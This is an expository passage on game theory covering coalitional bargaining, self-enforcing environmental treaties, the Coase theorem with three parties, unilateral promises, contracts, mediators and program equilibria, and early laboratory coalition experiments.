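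The theorem explains how promises can hold without a court, but it predicts very little because it allows many different equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can hold the other down to a payoff of 1. The players could repeat a cycle in which both cooperate for two rounds and only the first player defects in the third. This gives them averages of 2.33 and 1.33, and since 1.33 is more than 1, the second player would accept this if sufficiently patient. Both players defecting forever is also an equilibrium.

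Punishing forever also raises the problem that coalition-proofness addresses. After a defection, both players face a payoff of 1 in every round and would gain by agreeing to cooperate again. If they expect to forgive each other, the threat of punishment does not deter defection. A better punishment is for the cheater to cooperate for one round while the other player defects, after which both cooperate again. The injured player earns 3 in that round, so they have no reason to forgive early. The cheater earns 3 and then 0 instead of 2 and 2, so cheating brings no gain if 3 ≤ 2 + 2δ, or δ ≥ 1/2. Under the same condition, the cheater does at least as well by accepting the punishment, because defecting again would earn 1 instead of 0 now but 0 instead of 2 in the next round, when the punishment would take place.

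Such punishments can be harder to find in large groups. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) studies a prisoner's dilemma among many countries and assumes that they act rationally both individually and as a group. The countries can sustain full cooperation only if there are few enough of them. The limit depends on the problem, and ranges from fewer than three countries to at least 200.

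### Bargaining over who joins

Chatterjee, Dutta and colleagues (1993), in *A Noncooperative Theory of Coalitional Bargaining*, extend Rubinstein's model to coalitions. They assume that signed agreements are binding, so their theory concerns which agreements the players sign. The game goes as follows:

1. A rule chooses one of the remaining players to make a proposal.
2. The proposer names a coalition that includes itself and a division of what that coalition can earn.
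3. The other members of the coalition reply in a fixed order, and any of them may refuse.
4. If all accept, they leave with their agreement, and the remaining players continue without them.
5. If one refuses, a round passes, and that player makes the next proposal.

With three or more players, subgame perfection no longer narrows the game to a single outcome. Theorists therefore concentrate on stationary strategies, in which a player's choice depends only on who is still in the game and the current offer.

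The lunch game, in which any pair can earn 8 and all three players can earn 9, shows why the coalition may be too small. A player who refuses an offer becomes the proposer, so players accept only offers of at least δ times what a proposer gets. With δ = 0.9, a proposer who forms a pair keeps 4.21 and pays the partner 3.79. A proposer who included both other players would have to pay each of them 3.79, leaving 1.42 of the 9. The proposer therefore forms a pair, and the extra 1 that all three could have earned is lost.

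The core of the lunch game is empty, but coalitions can also be too small in games with a nonempty core. In one of Ray's examples, an employer can produce 1 with one worker and, say, 1.2 with two, while the workers can produce nothing without the employer. Paying each worker 0.2 and leaving 0.8 for the employer is in the core. But a worker who is offered 0.2 can refuse and then propose to form a pair with the employer and split the output almost equally. Patient players get about 0.5 each in a pair and only 0.4 each if all three share equally, so every proposer forms a pair and one worker is left out. Without the extra 0.2, this is the glove game with the employer as L, who then gets half, compared with two thirds at the Shapley value and everything in the core.

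Suppose that adding members always increases a coalition's total earnings. Patient players will then all join together, regardless of who proposes first, only if no smaller coalition earns more per member than the whole group. The three towns that shared a water plant meet this condition, since they save an average of 6.7 million dollars each as a group of three and at most 5 million each as a pair. Now suppose instead that players 1 and 2 can earn 3 without player 3, all three can earn 4, and no other coalition can earn anything. Players 1 and 2 would rather split 3 between two than 4 among three, so they exclude player 3 if either of them proposes first. If player 3 proposes first, it offers them 1.5 each and keeps 1, so all three join and earn the full 4.

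Delay can occur when a weak player benefits from waiting. Suppose player 1 can earn 50 with any one of three stronger players, any two of whom can earn 100 together. Each strong player can get about 50 by pairing with another strong player, so player 1 would have to give up almost all of the 50 to attract a partner. Player 1 does better by making an offer that someone is sure to refuse. Two strong players then pair off, and player 1 splits 50 with the last one. Ray does not take this delay very seriously, because it would disappear if player 1 could pass. The low value of player 1's early offers is the more robust part of the example.

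Renegotiation can prevent some of the waste. In the lunch game, a pair that had already signed could invite the third player in and share the extra 1. Ray and Vohra report that renegotiation restores efficiency under certain conditions when coalitions do not affect each other, but not in general when they do.

In *Sequential Formation of Coalitions in Games with Externalities and Fixed Payoff Division*, Bloch lets each coalition's payoff depend on the whole partition but fixes how members divide that payoff, so players negotiate only over who joins. Bloch proves that bargaining with stationary strategies can reach any core-stable partition, although some games have no stationary equilibrium. In *Endogenous Coalition Structures*, Ray and Vohra (1999) also let coalitions affect each other's payoffs but keep the division negotiable, so a proposal must specify a division for every partition that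 might eventually form.

When a coalition's actions affect outsiders, players can have another reason to stay out. In an example from Ray and Vohra's survey, three players provide a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they contribute. They get 12 each if all cooperate and 6 each if nobody does. If one stays out and the other two cooperate, the outsider gets 16 and the others get 7 each. The first player to move stays out, knowing that the other two will still cooperate because 7 is better than 6. This reduces the total payoff from 36 to 30. In the market with three firms, by contrast, the two remaining firms would split up, so leaving was not profitable.

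### A treaty that countries are free to leave

Environmental treaties raise the same problem on a larger scale. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) starts from the fact that no third party can enforce them. Barrett and, independently, Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco modelled a treaty as stable if no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. In the simplest version, there are n countries, and country i cuts its pollution by qᵢ. Its payoff is bQ − c qᵢ²/2, where Q is the total cut by all countries, b is the country's gain from each unit cut, and c qᵢ²/2 is the cost of its own cuts.

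A country that acts alone compares its own gain of b from another unit with the extra cost cqᵢ, so it cuts b/c. If k countries sign a treaty that maximises their joint payoff, they count the gain to all k members, so each cuts kb/c. Outsiders still cut b/c, whatever the members do. To simplify the numbers, let b = c = 1, so that b²/c = 1. The total cut is then k² + n − k, which gives

payoff of a member = n − k + k²/2,

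payoff of an outsider = k² + n − k − 1/2.

The table shows the payoffs for ten countries. A treaty with one member is the same as no treaty.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 21.5 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 29.5 |
| 6 | 22 | 39.5 |
| 7 | 27.5 | 51.5 |
| 8 | 34 | 65.5 |
| 9 | 41.5 | 81.5 |
| 10 | 50 | – |

If all ten countries join, each gets 50, compared with 9.5 without a treaty. But a country that leaves the full treaty gets 81.5. It lowers its own cut from 10 units to 1, which saves 49.5 in costs, and the other nine each lower theirs from 10 units to 9. The total cut falls by 18 units, which reduces the country's benefit by 18, so it gains 31.5 by leaving.

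A member stays in a treaty of k countries if its payoff is at least as high as an outsider's payoff under a treaty of k − 1. With the formulas above, this condition becomes (k − 1)(k − 3) ≤ 0, so no treaty with more than three members is stable. In a treaty of three, each member gets 11.5 and would get the same by leaving. An outsider gets 15.5 and would get 14 by joining, so it stays out. The ten countries earn 143 in total, compared with 95 without a treaty and 500 with full cooperation.

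The number of countries cancels out of the condition, so the limit would be three members even with a hundred countries. The treaty would achieve about 0.1% of the possible gain in that case, compared with 12% for ten countries. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2018) analyse a related model with two types of country, which differ in how much pollution harms them, and find that this difference does not make the stable treaty any larger.

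The treaty is self-enforcing only in the sense that countries are free to join or leave. The model assumes that members keep their promises. A member of the three-country treaty that secretly cut 1 unit instead of 3 would lose 2 in benefits and save 4 in costs. Preventing this would require an enforced contract or the threat of future punishment.

The limit of three also depends on the standard model's assumption that when a country leaves, the other members stay. Suppose instead that members leave one at a time, cannot return, and foresee who will follow. If a country left a treaty of five, another would follow, leaving three members. The first country would then get 15.5 instead of 17.5, so it stays, and five is stable. Treaties of six and seven shrink to five, because an outsider then gets 29.5, more than a member of either treaty gets. But a member of a treaty of eight gets 34, so eight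 is stable too. Treaties of nine and ten shrink to eight. With foresight, the largest stable treaty therefore has eight members, and the ten countries earn 403 in total.

Real treaties are larger than the standard model predicts. Harstad notes in *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* that environmental treaties have 25 members on average, and that more than three quarters have over five. In the first period of the Kyoto Protocol, 35 countries committed to cutting their emissions by an average of 5% from 1990 levels. One explanation is that large treaties require smaller cuts. Suppose members make only a fifth of the cuts that would maximise their joint payoff. If all ten countries join, each cuts 2 units and gets a payoff of 18. A country that left would get 16.7, because the other nine would then cut only 1.8 units each. The full treaty is therefore stable, and its total payoff of 180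 exceeds the 143 from the ambitious treaty with three members. Karp and Simon consider lowering costs instead, and measure the smallest reduction that would support a treaty of any chosen size.

### Protocols and assumed enforcement

Coalitional models assume that agreements are enforced and leave out the order of offers. Strategic models can explain why agreements hold, but their predictions may depend on the bargaining protocol, the rules about who proposes and who may reply.

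In the majority game, any two of three players can share 1, and how they divide it can depend heavily on the bargaining protocol. If the player who refuses an offer makes the next one, two patient players form a coalition and split the 1 about equally. If each proposer is chosen at random, every player expects 1/3 after a refusal and so accepts an offer of about 1/3, which leaves the proposer about 2/3. Montero (2021), in *Coalition Formation in Games with Externalities*, finds that randomly chosen proposers also tend to have a large advantage when coalitions affect each other, and that the result may still be inefficient.

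Some results hold for many protocols. Ray and Vohra let the player who refuses make the next proposal with probability μ. With two players, any positive μ leads to an equal split as δ approaches 1. Even with μ at 0.1, the responder gets 0.476 when δ is 0.99. They also prove that, for any positive μ, patient players can immediately form a coalition of everyone, whoever proposes first, only if no smaller coalition earns more per member. So the warning that coalitions may be too small is more reliable than the exact payoffs.

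Theorists can also start from a solution and design a protocol that produces it. In *A Noncooperative View of Coalition Formation and the Core*, Motty Perry and Philip Reny (1992) argue that the usual story behind the core involves offers and counteroffers that the core itself does not model, and they supply a bargaining game that leads to the core. Hart and Mas-Colell's *Bargaining and Value* gives a single procedure that leads to the Shapley value when utility is transferable and to the Nash solution when only the whole group can produce anything.

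In the simplest form of Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure, chance picks a proposer, who must make an offer to everyone and drops out with nothing if anyone refuses. In the glove game, L can keep the whole 1 when proposing, because the others would earn nothing without L. If R1 or R2 proposes, L and the other right-glove owner could split 1 equally without the proposer, so the proposer must offer them half each and keep nothing. L therefore gets 1 a third of the time and 1/2 otherwise, which averages 2/3. R1 and R2 average 1/6 each, and these averages are the players' Shapley values. Ray and Vohra object that such rules are not meant to describe how people bargain, and that requiring an offer to everyone rules out the smaller coalitions that can cause waste.

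Serrano defends these derivations as a way to understand a solution other than through its axioms, and as a source of simple procedures that institutions could use. Many of the procedures depend on what each coalition can earn, so a planner who lacks that information cannot use them without changes. Serrano also welcomes models that combine elements of cooperative and non-cooperative theory, such as coalitional bargaining, which treats negotiations as strategic but still assumes that signed agreements bind. Coalitional models also need strategic assumptions about how outsiders respond.

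Deciding between protocols requires evidence about how people negotiate. Serrano expects field evidence to be harder to get than laboratory evidence, because researchers in the field would first have to check how well a characteristic function describes the situation.

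## Theorems on contracts, mediators and programs that commit

The rules of a non-cooperative game can include an enforcer. Signing a contract is then a move like any other, and we can ask whether self-interested players would sign and what they would do afterwards.

### A contract for the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. Suppose a court will enforce a contract under which whoever defects alone pays the other player 2. The payoffs become:

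| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| First defects | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the second player does, the first now gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. The same holds for the second player, so both cooperate. Any payment above 1 would be enough, and neither player pays anything when both cooperate.

A contract normally needs consent. Suppose both players accept or refuse simultaneously before playing, and the contract takes effect only if both accept. If both accept, they cooperate and get 2 each. Otherwise they defect and get 1 each. Both accepting is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, but so is both refusing, because a player who expects the other to refuse gets 1 either way.

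Mutual refusal is a fragile equilibrium. Accepting is never worse than refusing and is sometimes better. Both players would gain by switching to acceptance together, and neither would then want to switch back, so mutual refusal is not coalition-proof. It disappears if the players vote in turn. A second voter who has seen the first accept will also accept, to get 2 rather than 1, and the first voter can foresee this and so accepts.

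The players must commit to the payment before they act. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Get It in Writing*, point out that voluntary gifts between players leave the Nash equilibria of a game unchanged, because a selfish player has no reason to send the gift once the other player has cooperated.

### Coase's claim and the third party

In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that private bargains could solve problems caused by externalities, the side effects of one party's activity on another, such as factory smoke that dirties a laundry's washing. According to what economists now call the Coase theorem, if rights are well defined, everyone has the same information, and bargaining costs nothing, the parties will agree on an efficient outcome, and it will be the same one whoever holds the legal right.

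Suppose factory A earns 3,000 and its smoke costs laundry C 7,000. If A has the right to pollute, C can pay it between 3,000 and 7,000 to close. If A must compensate C, it owes more than it earns, so it closes. The smoke stops in either case, but the law determines who gets the gain of 4,000.

Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen found in 1981 that this argument can fail with three parties. *The empty core in the Coase theorem* (Guzzini and Palestrini, 2009) sets out Aivazian and Callen's example, which adds a second factory, B. If the factories may pollute freely, the firms can earn the following amounts, in thousands.

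| Firms that agree | Joint earnings |
|---|---|
| A alone | 3 |
| B alone | 8 |
| C alone | 24 |
| A and B | 15 |
| A and C | 31 |
| B and C | 36 |
| All three | 40 |

The efficient outcome is for the laundry to pay both factories to close, which gives the three firms a total of 40. As in the majority game, the pairs can earn too much on their own. The three pairs' earnings add up to 82, more than twice 40, so the core is empty. If the firms divide the 40 into 5, 10 and 25, for example, A and C can leave and take 5.5 and 25.5.

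Subtracting what each firm earns alone leaves a simpler game, in which any pair gains 4 and all three together gain 5. It has the same structure as the lunch game, where a pair earned 8 and all three together earned 9. Robson (2012) proves in *Transaction Costs can Encourage Coasean Bargaining* that Coasean bargaining among three parties is always equivalent to a majority game with unequal players, and that the Coase theorem fails exactly when the core of that game is empty.

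If the factories are liable for the damage, the problem disappears. Their smoke costs the laundry 16, but together they can earn only 15, so they cannot afford to continue. C closes them and keeps all 40. Contrary to Coase's argument, who holds the legal right therefore affects whether a stable bargain exists.

Coase replied that a world without transaction costs is worth studying only as a step towards the real one. But transaction costs don't necessarily prevent an empty core. Suppose each agreement costs 1 for every firm that joins it. The agreement among all three firms then costs 3. An arrangement in which each pair works together half the time also costs 3, because each of the three pairs costs 2 when it works full time. The test for an empty core therefore has the same result as before. The core is empty in more cases if an agreement's cost rises faster than the number of firms in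 it, as Aivazian and Callen showed in 2003, and in fewer cases if the cost rises more slowly.

The smoke can stop even when the core is empty. Guzzini and Palestrini cite Peter Bernholz's argument that binding contracts end the cycle if nobody can leave one without the consent of everyone who signed it. As in the lunch game, a pair that has signed can still invite the third firm in and share the extra 1. Guzzini and Palestrini show that reputation can also stabilise the agreement if each broken contract makes the next one costly enough. The division then depends on who signed first, but both factories close.

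### Promises that need no acceptance

The contract in the prisoner's dilemma needed both players' signatures. Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, study what happens if each player can make binding promises without the other's consent. Both players simultaneously announce what they will pay for each combination of actions, then play the game with the changed payoffs. Bargaining costs nothing, both players have full information, and a court enforces every promise, so Coase's conditions appear to hold.

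Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs:

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| First defects | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

Defecting against a cooperator raises a player's payoff by 2 and lowers the other's by 3. If each player promised to pay the other 2 for cooperating, cooperation would be at least as good as defection whatever the other player did. But if the second player makes this promise, the first can do better by instead promising to pay the second 1.1 for each act of cooperation by either player, including its own.

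The first player has now made defecting its own better choice, whatever the second player does. Against a cooperator it would get 1.8 by cooperating and 2.9 by defecting, and against a defector it would get −0.1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. The second player can foresee that the first will defect, but it cooperates anyway because it gets −1 + 1.1 = 0.1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. The first player's payoff rises from 2 to 2.9, while the total payoff falls from 4 to 3.

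Jackson and Wilkie define a player's solo payoff as the most it could get if no other player could make promises. In this example, a player could defect and pay the other just over 1 to cooperate, so the solo payoff is 3. With two players, an outcome can be an equilibrium only if it gives each player at least their solo payoff, because either player can cancel the other's promises by promising the same amounts back, and then add promises of its own. Here the solo payoffs add up to 6, but the players can get at most 4 in total.

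Other versions of the prisoner's dilemma pass the test. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other player gets 0. The solo payoff is again 3, and promises can sustain cooperation. Promises can also sustain it with the first contract's payoffs, which are 2, 1, 3 and 0 in the same order, where the solo payoff is 2. The incentive to defect is similar in all three games, so whether promises work depends on the exact payoffs.

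Promises can even destroy an efficient outcome that was already an equilibrium. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives an example with two drivers heading towards each other. If only the first swerves, the first gets 1 and the second gets 2. If only the second swerves, the first gets 2 and the second gets 0. Each gets 0 if both swerve and −10 if they crash. Suppose the first driver promises to pay the second 20 if only the first swerves. The first driver is then better off driving straight whatever the second does, getting 2 instead of 0 if the second swerves and −10 instead of −19 if the second drives straight. The second driver therefore swerves, and the first gets 2 without paying anything. Their total payoff is 2, but it would have been 3 if only the first had swerved.

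Promises work much better with three or more players. Suppose one player promises 100 to each of the others if it defects. With two players, the other could cancel this commitment by promising the 100 back, but with three, one of the others would have to promise 200 to cancel it and would receive only 100 from the original promise. Jackson and Wilkie prove that promises among three or more players can support any combination of actions that every player likes at least as much as some Nash equilibrium of the original game.

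Two players can therefore solve their problem by bringing in a third party who has no moves in the game and holds their deposits. But the theorem covers only cases where a single player changes its promises. If all the players except one could coordinate, they could cancel the remaining player's commitments, and the outcome would often be inefficient again.

### Making promises in small steps

Geffner and colleagues solve the two-player problem by limiting how much anyone can promise at once. In each round, the players promise to pay each other or to destroy some of their own payoff, up to a small cap for each outcome. Everyone sees the promises and votes on whether to continue. As soon as anyone votes to stop, the players play the game with all the promises made so far in force.

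This works in Jackson and Wilkie's first example with a cap of 0.5. In each of four rounds, each player promises to destroy another 0.5 of its payoff if it defects alone. After four rounds, a lone defector gets 4 − 2 = 2, which is no better than cooperating, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. If either player departs from this plan, the other stops the rounds and both defect.

The threat to defect is credible because mutual defection remains an equilibrium throughout. A player who cooperates alone gets −1 instead of 0, and a single promise of 0.5 is too small to offset that loss. Anyone who departs from the plan therefore gets at most 0 instead of 2. If players paid the money to the other player instead of destroying it, cooperating alone would eventually become worthwhile, and the threat would no longer be credible.

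Geffner and colleagues prove a general theorem of this kind for finite games. If a division of the maximum welfare gives each player more than some Nash equilibrium of the original game does, then for some cap size, the game with rounds of promises has a subgame-perfect equilibrium that produces exactly that division.

The theorem requires an equilibrium that survives small changes in the payoffs, as the great majority of equilibria do. In one exception, two players get 5 each in equilibrium, but the first is indifferent between two actions. A tiny promise by the first player can break this indifference and make the only equilibrium an outcome that gives the first player 9 and the second 2, so the second player has no effective threat.

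Making promises in small steps can also protect the player who needs compensation. Suppose two players each choose A or B. Each gets 0 if both choose A and −2 if their choices differ. If both choose B, the first player gets 10 and the second gets −3. With a single round of promises, the first player needs to offer only slightly more than 1 to make both choosing B an equilibrium, because the second player would get −2 by switching to A. That leaves the second player with about −2, which is worse than the 0 from both choosing A. If promises are capped at 1 per round, the first player can instead promise 1 in each of six rounds, which leaves the first player with 4 and the second with 3. If the first player stops early, both choose A.

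Another procedure allows any promises and then lets each player veto the whole set. This leads to nearly the same outcomes, but Geffner and colleagues consider it unrealistic to let players cancel other people's binding promises. Neither procedure guarantees that players will choose a good equilibrium, and they may disagree about how to divide the gains. Geffner and colleagues suggest fixing a default in advance, such as an equal split.

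### When one agent writes the contract

Christoffersen and colleagues prove a stronger theorem for Markov games in which only one player can propose a contract. In each round of a Markov game, every player sees the state of their surroundings and chooses an action. The state and the actions determine the rewards and the chances of each possible next state. Later rewards count for less, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

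Before play begins, one fixed agent proposes a contract. It can set payments between agents for every combination of state and actions, and payments on signing. If everyone accepts, the payments apply throughout the game. Otherwise, the agents play without a contract. The theorem is that every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises welfare if the proposer can choose from a rich enough set of contracts.

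The proof begins with the most that the proposer could hope to get. Let W be the maximum welfare and let d(j) be what agent j would get without a contract. No agent j will accept less than d(j), so the proposer can get at most W minus the sum of the other agents' d(j). A contract with two parts achieves this limit:

1. Any agent that departs from a chosen welfare-maximising plan pays a fine at least as large as anything it could gain by doing so.
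2. On signing, each other agent j pays the proposer whatever the plan would give it above d(j).

The proposer can reach the limit only if the total is W, so a self-interested proposer chooses a plan that maximises welfare. But the others are then indifferent between accepting and refusing. If they refused, the proposer could leave each of them a tiny gain to make them accept, but it could always do slightly better by leaving them slightly less. It would therefore have no best offer, just as there is no largest number below 1. An equilibrium requires a best offer, so there can be no equilibrium in which the others refuse.

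The proposer therefore gets all the gains. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Without a contract, both defect and get 1. With one, the proposer charges the other player 1 for signing and both cooperate, so the proposer ends up with 3 and the other player with 1. In the common-fund game, where ten people can double their coins, the proposer ends up with 11 coins and the other nine people with one each. Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge that this may be unfair and suggest limiting the payments a contract can require, though this might reduce welfare.

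The theorem also depends on how the agents vote. The proof treats each agent as if its own vote decided whether the contract takes effect. If the agents vote at the same time and everyone must accept, they can all refuse a contract that would benefit them, because no single vote would change the result. Voting in turn would remove this equilibrium, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

Having only one proposer is essential, because a single proposer who can collect all the gains has no incentive to distort the outcome. If two agents can propose contracts at different times, the first may choose one that leads to a state where it can safely reject the second's offer. This would strengthen its later bargaining position but could reduce welfare in the meantime. A similar problem arises in Jackson and Wilkie's model, where both players use their promises to gain an advantage over each other.

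### Mediators

A mediator offers another way to make cooperation conditional, without any payments. Players may delegate their choice to the mediator, which then acts for them by a rule that everyone knows in advance. Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz developed the theory of such mediators in a 2009 paper. In the prisoner's dilemma, a suitable rule is to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. The first player's payoffs are then:

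| First player's choice | Second delegates | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperate | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is better if the other player also delegates. Mutual delegation is therefore an equilibrium, in which the players cooperate and get 2 each. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because a player gains nothing by delegating when the other defects.

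The mediator must be able to act for players who delegate to it, but it has no power over those who keep control of their own actions. Advice alone would not be enough, since a player advised to cooperate would still gain by defecting. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares mediators to navigation systems, which could coordinate the routes of all the drivers who let them choose.

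With more players, the designer has to decide what the mediator should do if only some of them delegate. Suppose, in the common-fund game again, that the mediator pays the delegators' coins into the fund only if at least six players delegate. If exactly six do, each of them gets 1.2. None of them wants to leave, because the mediator would then keep the other five's coins out of the fund and everyone would get 1. The four outsiders get 2.2 each and have no reason to join.

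This resembles the problem of the climate treaty that countries are free to leave. If all ten people delegated under this rule, each would get 2, but anyone who left would get 2.8 by free-riding on the others. All ten delegate in equilibrium only if the mediator requires unanimity, and then a single refusal, even by mistake, leaves everyone with 1.

### Programs that read each other

Players can also commit without a mediator if each can make its action depend on the other's commitment. In 2004 Tennenholtz proposed a model in which each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. A program can read the other player's program before it chooses. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players could submit this one:

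```
if the other program's text is identical to mine:
    cooperate
otherwise:
    defect
```

Two copies of this program cooperate, and each player gets 2. A player who submits anything else gets at most 1, because the other player's program then defects, so both players submitting this program is a Nash equilibrium. The program only compares two texts, so it does not have to predict what the other program will do. Both players submitting a program that always defects is also an equilibrium.

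Whatever runs the programs enforces the commitments. A player who could replace its program after the other had committed would choose one that defects. The players also need to know that the code they read is the code that will run.

Conditional commitments can contradict each other or leave the outcome undetermined if the players state them loosely. If one player commits to doing the same as the other, and the other commits to doing the opposite, no pair of actions satisfies both commitments. If both commit to doing the same as the other, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy the commitments. In 2010 Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet avoided these problems by having each player choose from a fixed set of commitments, with a rule that specifies what happens for every pair of choices.

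Under the commitment folk theorem for two players, conditional commitments can support any payoffs the players could reach together, provided that each gets at least the lowest payoff the other could force on it. This resembles the folk theorem for repeated games, except that the players meet only once, and it leaves the same difficulty of choosing among many equilibria.

Exact matching is fragile. If one player adds a space or renames a variable, the two programs no longer match and both defect, even though they would otherwise behave identically. Two players who want to cooperate but write their programs independently will almost certainly fail, so they have to agree on the exact text before the game starts.

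A more tolerant program could simulate the other and copy its choice, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that avoids this by cooperating immediately with a small probability and otherwise simulating the other program and copying its choice. When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates immediately, and every program before it copies that choice. If the probability is 0.1, the chain contains ten programs on average.

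A program that always defects receives cooperation a tenth of the time, so its expected payoff is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2. A program that always cooperates gets 2, and one that cooperates with probability c gets 1.2 + 0.8c. Cooperating is therefore the best response, and the wording of the opponent's program no longer matters. The drawbacks are that the simulations take time and an opponent can exploit the simulating program slightly.

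### One theorem for several devices

Theorem 1 of Tewolde and colleagues brings several of these results together. Suppose a game has a Nash equilibrium s, and some combination of actions a gives every player a higher payoff than s. In a social dilemma, s is usually mutual defection and a is mutual cooperation. By this theorem, players with access to mediators or contracts can get the payoffs from a in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The same is true if they play repeatedly with the same partners, or with changing partners when they can see full records of past play, provided another round is likely enough.

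The proofs all use s as a threat. With a mediator, players propose a rule that plays a if everyone delegates, and plays each delegate's part of s otherwise. With a contract, anyone who plays their part of a collects a fixed sum from every other player, and the payments cancel out if everyone does so. With a sum of 2, this matches the first contract for the prisoner's dilemma, because a net payment remains only when one player defects alone. The players vote for these proposals and revert to s if any other proposal wins.

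When partners change, the proof needs a rule about reputation. Every player starts in good standing and loses it by failing to cooperate when all of its partners are in good standing. Players defect against anyone in bad standing, which does not harm their own standing. To apply this rule, a player has to know whether a partner's past defections were justified, which depends on the records of that partner's earlier partners. For players who can see only their current partners' records, Tewolde and colleagues prove a weaker result, with a Nash equilibrium that may rely on threats that are not credible.

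The theorem does not rule out bad equilibria, such as one in which everyone defects throughout and rejects any contract. It also applies only to outcomes that make every player better off before any payments. In the game where both choosing B gives 10 and −3, no combination of actions gives the second player more than 0. A mediator, repetition or reputation cannot make that player willing to choose B, but a contract that transfers 6 from the first player to the second can.

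Tewolde and colleagues also summarise Jackson and Wilkie as showing that unilateral promises will not achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. That is too strong, because the claim holds only for some payoffs. It still helps to explain why every player must accept a contract in *CoopEval*, which also tests these devices on language models.

### Missing clauses, hidden actions and outsiders

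These theorems assume that a contract can cover every situation. If ten agents have five actions each, a fully general contract specifies payments for 9,765,625 combinations of actions in every state. Christoffersen and colleagues show that a much smaller contract is enough if the next state always reveals who departed from the plan, because the payments can then depend on just the current state and the next one. They wrote the contracts for their training experiments by hand, and consider it an open problem to find terms that are flexible enough to work but simple enough for agents to learn.

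Simple terms can leave loopholes. A contract that pays people for each piece of litter they collect also rewards someone for dropping litter and then collecting it. A more detailed contract could exclude this, but only if its author anticipated it.

The enforcer must also be able to verify what the players did. Suppose a court can prove a lone defection in the prisoner's dilemma only a quarter of the time. The fine would then have to exceed 4 for cooperation to be worthwhile, which is more than the 3 a lone defector earns. The fine deters players less if they cannot pay it, so they might have to deposit the money in advance. Christoffersen and colleagues avoid the issue by changing the agents' rewards directly, which makes it impossible to break a contract. Jackson and Wilkie assume that a court can observe every action, and mention bonds and reputation as other ways to enforce promises.

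Even a perfectly enforced contract can harm people who did not sign it. In the market with three firms, a contract to restrict output would cut the quantity from 9 to 6 and raise the price from 3 to 6. The firms' total profit would rise by 9, from 27 to 36. The customers' benefit (what they would have been willing to pay minus what they do pay) would fall by 22.5, from 40.5 to 18. This contract maximises welfare if only the firms count as players.

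Jackson and Wilkie's results suggest that firms might sustain monopoly profits without a joint contract. Two firms that compete on price can sustain the monopoly price if each promises to pay the other half the monopoly profit whenever it undercuts. Two firms that choose quantities cannot sustain the monopoly outcome through such promises, because their solo payoffs add up to more than the monopoly profit, but three or more quantity-setting firms can.

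Coase's argument implies that the customers should join the bargain, since they would gain by paying the firms between 9 and 22.5 to keep competing. But with thousands of customers, each would prefer the others to pay, so they would face a social dilemma of their own. Sometimes the people who would lose cannot take part in the bargain. Jackson and Wilkie point to a 1987 model by Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton, in which a seller and its customer sign a contract that keeps a competitor out of the market. The outcome is inefficient, and the competitor cannot make either of them a better offer before they sign.

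## Evidence from people: laboratory bargaining and matching markets

Theories of the three-person majority game give divisions ranging from a third for each player to about two thirds for the proposer. Experimenters have had people play such games since the early 1950s, partly to find out which of these divisions, if any, matches what people do.

### Who joins and who gets what

In 1952 Nash and the mathematician John Milnor helped to run some of the first experiments, which tested many-player game theory at RAND, a California research institute that worked for the US Air Force. They published the results with two colleagues in 1954. The players bargained freely over coalitions. How often a player joined one depended partly on how talkative they were, which a characteristic function does not include. According to a biography of Nash quoted in *Milnor, Nash, and Game Theory at RAND* (2015),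 the results left the designers with little confidence in the theory's predictions. Milnor lost all interest in mathematical models of social interaction.

Personal differences also mattered in a much larger online experiment from 2025, *Measured but Not Induced Perspective-taking Predicts Success in Coalition Formation*, in which 726 people in groups of three played transport companies of sizes 4, 3 and 2. A coalition needed a total size of at least 5 to win, so any two companies could win together, as in the majority game. Prompting people to consider the others' point of view did not help them, but people who were already more inclined to do so had more success. The stakes were low, since everyone took home between £2.50 and £5.

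*Too Big to Prevail* predicts that a player can lose by being too strong when coalition members can renegotiate the split after the coalition has formed, and its experiments confirm this. Suppose the three transport companies know that any two of them will end up sharing their earnings in proportion to size. The smallest would get 2/5 with the middle company but only 2/6 with the largest, and the middle company would get 3/5 with the smallest but only 3/7 with the largest. The two smaller companies therefore pair up and leave the largest out. If the companies could bind themselves to an even split, the largest would be as good a partner as any other.

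Half a century after RAND, Nash returned to the subject in *The Agencies Method for Modeling Coalitions and Cooperation in Games* (2008). He treated cooperation as a series of acceptances, in which one player lets another act for it, and worked out the results for computed players. Nagel, Nash and colleagues then tested the idea on people in *The Agencies Method for Coalition Formation in Experimental Games* (2012). Three players of unequal strength played together for many rounds. In each round they could hand their power to one of the group, who then divided the coalition's earnings freely.

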